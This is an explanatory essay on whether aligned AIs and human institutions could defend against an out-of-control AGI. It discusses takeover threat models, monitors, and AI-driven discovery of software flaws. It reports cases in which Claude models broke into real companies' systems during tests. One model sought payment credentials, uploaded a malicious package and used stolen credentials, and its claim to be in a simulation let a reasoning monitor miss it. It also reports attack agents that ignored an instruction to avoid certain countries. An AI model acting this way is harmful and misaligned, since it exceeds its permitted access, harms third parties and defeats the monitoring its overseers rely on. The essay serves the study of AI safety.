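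Byrnes also doesn't expect a world of many evenly matched AGIs to last. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has proposed that aligned AIs could use up the "free energy" an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively, meaning unexploited opportunities such as poorly secured chips, untapped profits and people who are easy to manipulate. Byrnes objects that what counts as an opportunity depends on who is looking. Even if moderately capable AGIs had spent five years spreading around the world, a superintelligence would find plenty that they had missed. An aligned AI might secure every data centre on Earth and then delete itself, but it would first need enough power to crush all its competitors, and the outcome would depend entirely on that one AI having the right goals.

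These conclusions rest on a minority view. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. His estimate of the computing power AGI would need is also disputed. One reader calculated that a model with one parameter for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would take up about 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. The reader acknowledged that the comparison between synapses and parameters is very rough. If AGI does need enormous data centres, governments can find and inspect them, so a ban is more likely to work. Aligned AGIs might also have years to strengthen the world's defences before a superintelligence appears.

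## What could give the defenders the advantage

An out-of-control AGI could steal, lie and threaten, but the defenders might have advantages too. They could start earlier, outnumber the attacker, work openly within the law and use the time before an attack to make the world harder to hurt.

### An earlier start

If the first AGIs are aligned and have some years before misaligned ones appear, they could get far ahead. A commenter on the forum LessWrong wrote that an AI aligned well enough to do research and run industry could bring its technology to the frontier and build factories on unclaimed resources in space. A misaligned AI that appeared later might match its technology but could not match its resources. The richer side could keep out engineered diseases with physical barriers, detectors and sterilisation. It could find almost any software flaw that a poorer attacker might find, and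 meet each nuclear attack with millions of drones and interceptors. If some device let a small group destroy everything, the commenter expected the richer side to discover it first and enforce a ban.

Another participant objected that an aligned AI would have to wait until people agreed to all this. Most people would be frightened by a fast-growing machine economy in space, whatever its makers told them, and would want to limit it. A takeover might also require less advanced AI than industry in space does, so an attacker could appear before the defenders had a large lead.

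The first commenter answered that a country whose AIs grew this fast could soon disarm its rivals, so governments would have to either negotiate a deal they could verify or race to expand. The defenders may well get permission to grow, then, but it might come during an arms race.

### Lawful access to money, computers and governments

The owners of an aligned AGI can rent data centres, borrow money, hire staff and call the police. Developers can also give defenders the best tools first. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would have access to its most powerful cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

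But a misaligned AGI has the same access as long as nobody finds out it is misaligned. It runs in the same data centres, and its owner pays the bills. Lawful access therefore helps the defenders more the faster they can detect an AGI that is only pretending to be on their side.

### Greater numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that aligned AIs could greatly outnumber misaligned ones. He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if the people who worry about AI gained no more influence and had no surprising new ideas.

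Karnofsky's case starts with AIs of roughly human ability, which developers train mostly to predict human text and then shape with rewards. Learning to predict text may give an AI a humanlike idea of what its supervisor wants, and a modest amount of reward may then be enough to make it act on that idea. Developers could also train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other AIs are dangerous, and check a random sample of their arguments in depth. Karnofsky thinks alignment at this level could be trivial or extremely hard. If it is easy and cheap, aligned AIs will be in the majority, and people can use them to set up standards and monitoring that keep misaligned AIs rare.

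In a footnote, Karnofsky says he liked Byrnes's 2022 essay and thought it raised good concerns, but it seemed to him to assume that there are fairly simple ways to destroy the world that only draconian measures could stop. He doubts this because capable people who want mass destruction, even if it harms them too, occasionally appear, and none has succeeded. Individuals who did enormous damage did it by gathering followers or running governments. He adds that misaligned AIs are less likely to attack if they expect to lose.

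If Byrnes is right that the most capable people have not wanted to kill everyone, there have been few serious attempts to learn from. An AGI that can copy itself would also need fewer followers than a person would. Having more defenders helps only if their strength combines, so a single cheap weapon of the kind Tyre describes could cancel that advantage.

Karnofsky considers three main objections to his picture, and thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. AIs might surpass their supervisors too quickly, even human-level AIs might have ambitious goals of their own, or attackers might have the advantage. But if each objection had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three are wrong would be only 22%. (The 40% is an illustration, not Karnofsky's figure.) His own claim is modest enough to be compatible with that result.

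### Whether new technology has favoured attackers before

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued more broadly from history that the offense-defense balance rarely changes, even when technology changes enormously. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither overrun the internet nor been eliminated. People in the 1970s might have expected disaster if they had known that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of people who die in wars has swung widely from year to year, but Tabarrok found almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013.

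His tentative explanation is that every attacker also has to defend. Invaders must hold the land they take, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attacks easier exposes the attackers too.

Cullen O'Keefe, who works on AI law and policy, was less reassured. He pointed out that deaths in war don't measure the balance, because strong defenses can make a war drag on and kill more people, as in the First World War. Territory might be a better guide. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago must have controlled far less than 1%. O'Keefe also thought a stable long-run average is little comfort to the losers. Strong states have often conquered or wiped out weaker ones, and an AGI would need the advantage only once, for long enough to take permanent control.

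He also doubted that Tabarrok's explanation would apply to an AI, because humans have weaknesses that an AI may not share. An AI that no longer needed human labour could make the air unbreathable without having to protect itself. O'Keefe first argued that the worst wars were also becoming deadlier, but backed away from this after a commenter replied that a few extreme events can easily look like a trend.

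Another commenter thought that people can't learn much about such an attacker from human wars, since the victor nearly always wants a livable world afterwards. Weapons that could make the planet unfit for civilisation already exist, and the defense so far has been to persuade people not to use them. The commenter suggested looking instead at conflicts between humans and rainforests, buffalo or rats. O'Keefe agreed that these might be better models in the extreme case. But he replied that an AI that wants to use nuclear weapons must first seize control of them, and whether humans can prevent that is still a question about offense and defense.

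Tabarrok's figures are good evidence that cheaper technology doesn't automatically empower small attackers. They are weaker evidence about an attacker that doesn't need people, though an AGI probably would need them at first.

### Time to harden society

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an August 2026 open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes the letter's more hopeful description of a "defenders' window" in which AI helps people fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years. Karnofsky had similarly imagined that AIs might become so good at finding and patching security holes that the advantage in cybersecurity would shift from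 attackers to defenders, and people could then contain even extremely capable AIs.

So far, AI has sped up finding security flaws much more than patching them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for these flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, and Coopersmith (2026) shared an earlier set with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

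| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the software's maintainers received about 21 reports of flaws a day and patched about three. The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws the models had flagged, and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. The totals may understate the defenders' progress, because Anthropic doesn't hear of every fix and some unreviewed reports may be false alarms.

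Anthropic said the bottleneck was the human capacity to check reports and to design and deploy patches. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Big companies cope better. Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, up from 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft fixed a record 622, as The Next Web reported. This supports LeCun's point about well-funded defenders, but an attacker can target software that nobody pays to maintain.

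Attackers didn't obviously benefit from the backlog in the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the security firm VulnCheck found attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery. That is 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. The count excludes flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret.

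Ezra and Zhang (2026) describe a later attack in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article in an investment firm's newsletter. On 31 August, one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program. Two flaws in the program had become public four days earlier. The agents wrote working attacks and broke into the first victim in under four hours, and the campaign eventually reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, half of them schools. The agents ran on a cheap model that anyone can download, and they ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries. An organisation that takes a week to install patches would still have been vulnerable when the attack began.

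Keeping a flaw secret until the patch is public may not give defenders much time either. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who had only a rough idea of what a flaw was about, but whose AI agents found it well before the patch was public.

The defenders did better in cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and were keeping their methods secret. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

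This is an example of an earlier start, because the developers found the danger before releasing the models and chose to warn people. They were also lucky that the switch had already begun. Willison (2026) had quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green in July as saying that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. But if two companies could find such weaknesses separately, a third might too, and it might use them before the rest of the internet has switched. There is no equivalent switch in biology, since people can't move to bodies that a new disease doesn't affect.

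### Models that broke into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. In these tests, a model attacks a practice machine to retrieve hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. This required an email address, which required a phone number, so the model looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency to buy a number. That failed, and lack of money delayed the model until it found a free email provider. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

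Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that its surroundings were real, it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed this to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between AIs and no goal beyond the assigned task. None of these models was an out-of-control AGI, and the incidents can't show how one would fight.

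One of the incidents took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't detect it until August. Its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. A model that tried to hide might have stayed undetected for longer.

Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Karnofsky's AI watchdogs could make the same mistake, though another layer would have caught this incident.

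The company learned from the episode as well. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This kind of learning helps the defenders in the numerical example, but only if the first attack is survivable.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The attacker's advantage looks clearest in biology, so it matters how much AI helps people with the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on a series of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with the safety filters turned off.

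Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

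These results support the view that physical work is a real barrier. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models were more than a year old by the end of 2026. The trial also tested amateurs, while an AGI with money could hire experienced technicians and lie to them about the purpose of the work.

### Language models and the AGI Byrnes fears

All these models are language models, and Byrnes worries about a different kind of AI. In an interview on the Doom Debates podcast in early 2026, he said he thinks language models couldn't wipe out humans and run the world by themselves. He found this only a little reassuring. When the host, Liron Shapira, asked whether they could take over while still lacking some abilities, he leaned towards no, but he later said he didn't know what a takeover requires.

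Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability from imitation, by learning to continue text as a human would. Companies then add some reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever produces a good result, but he considers this a thin layer. The AGI he fears would get its ability mainly from pursuing results, as he thinks human brains do. He expects such an AGI to be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to make it kind. He therefore thinks Claude's friendliness is no evidence either way about more powerful AIs. Even setting aside his doubt that there will be any good AIs, he called the story in which they protect people from bad ones "dubious and scary".

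He illustrated the difference by imagining millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new training data. He doesn't think they would build up science and technology from scratch, as humanity did. The cryptographic discoveries show that work with language models can produce important new mathematics. This doesn't contradict Byrnes, who accepts that a language model might reach a new concept from existing knowledge but doubts that it could absorb the concept and keep building on it for months or years.

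A commenter on LessWrong suggested a way around this, in which a million copies of a model each gather a week of experience and developers train the next model on the results. Byrnes expected the models to lock in their own mistakes and get dumber over time. Another commenter thought that experiments and human review could catch the mistakes. If a method like this does work, Byrnes expects it to make language models ruthless too.

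If Byrnes is right, the behaviour of current models is weak evidence of how a later AGI would behave. The evidence about the defenders is more relevant, because much of it concerns people and institutions that would still be there. Language models could also help the defenders before the new kind of AGI arrives, especially if the models learn to check and install patches as well as find flaws. But Byrnes guesses that superintelligence would follow at most about two years after that AGI arrives. At the mid-2026 rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws Anthropic has already reported to them, even with no new reports.
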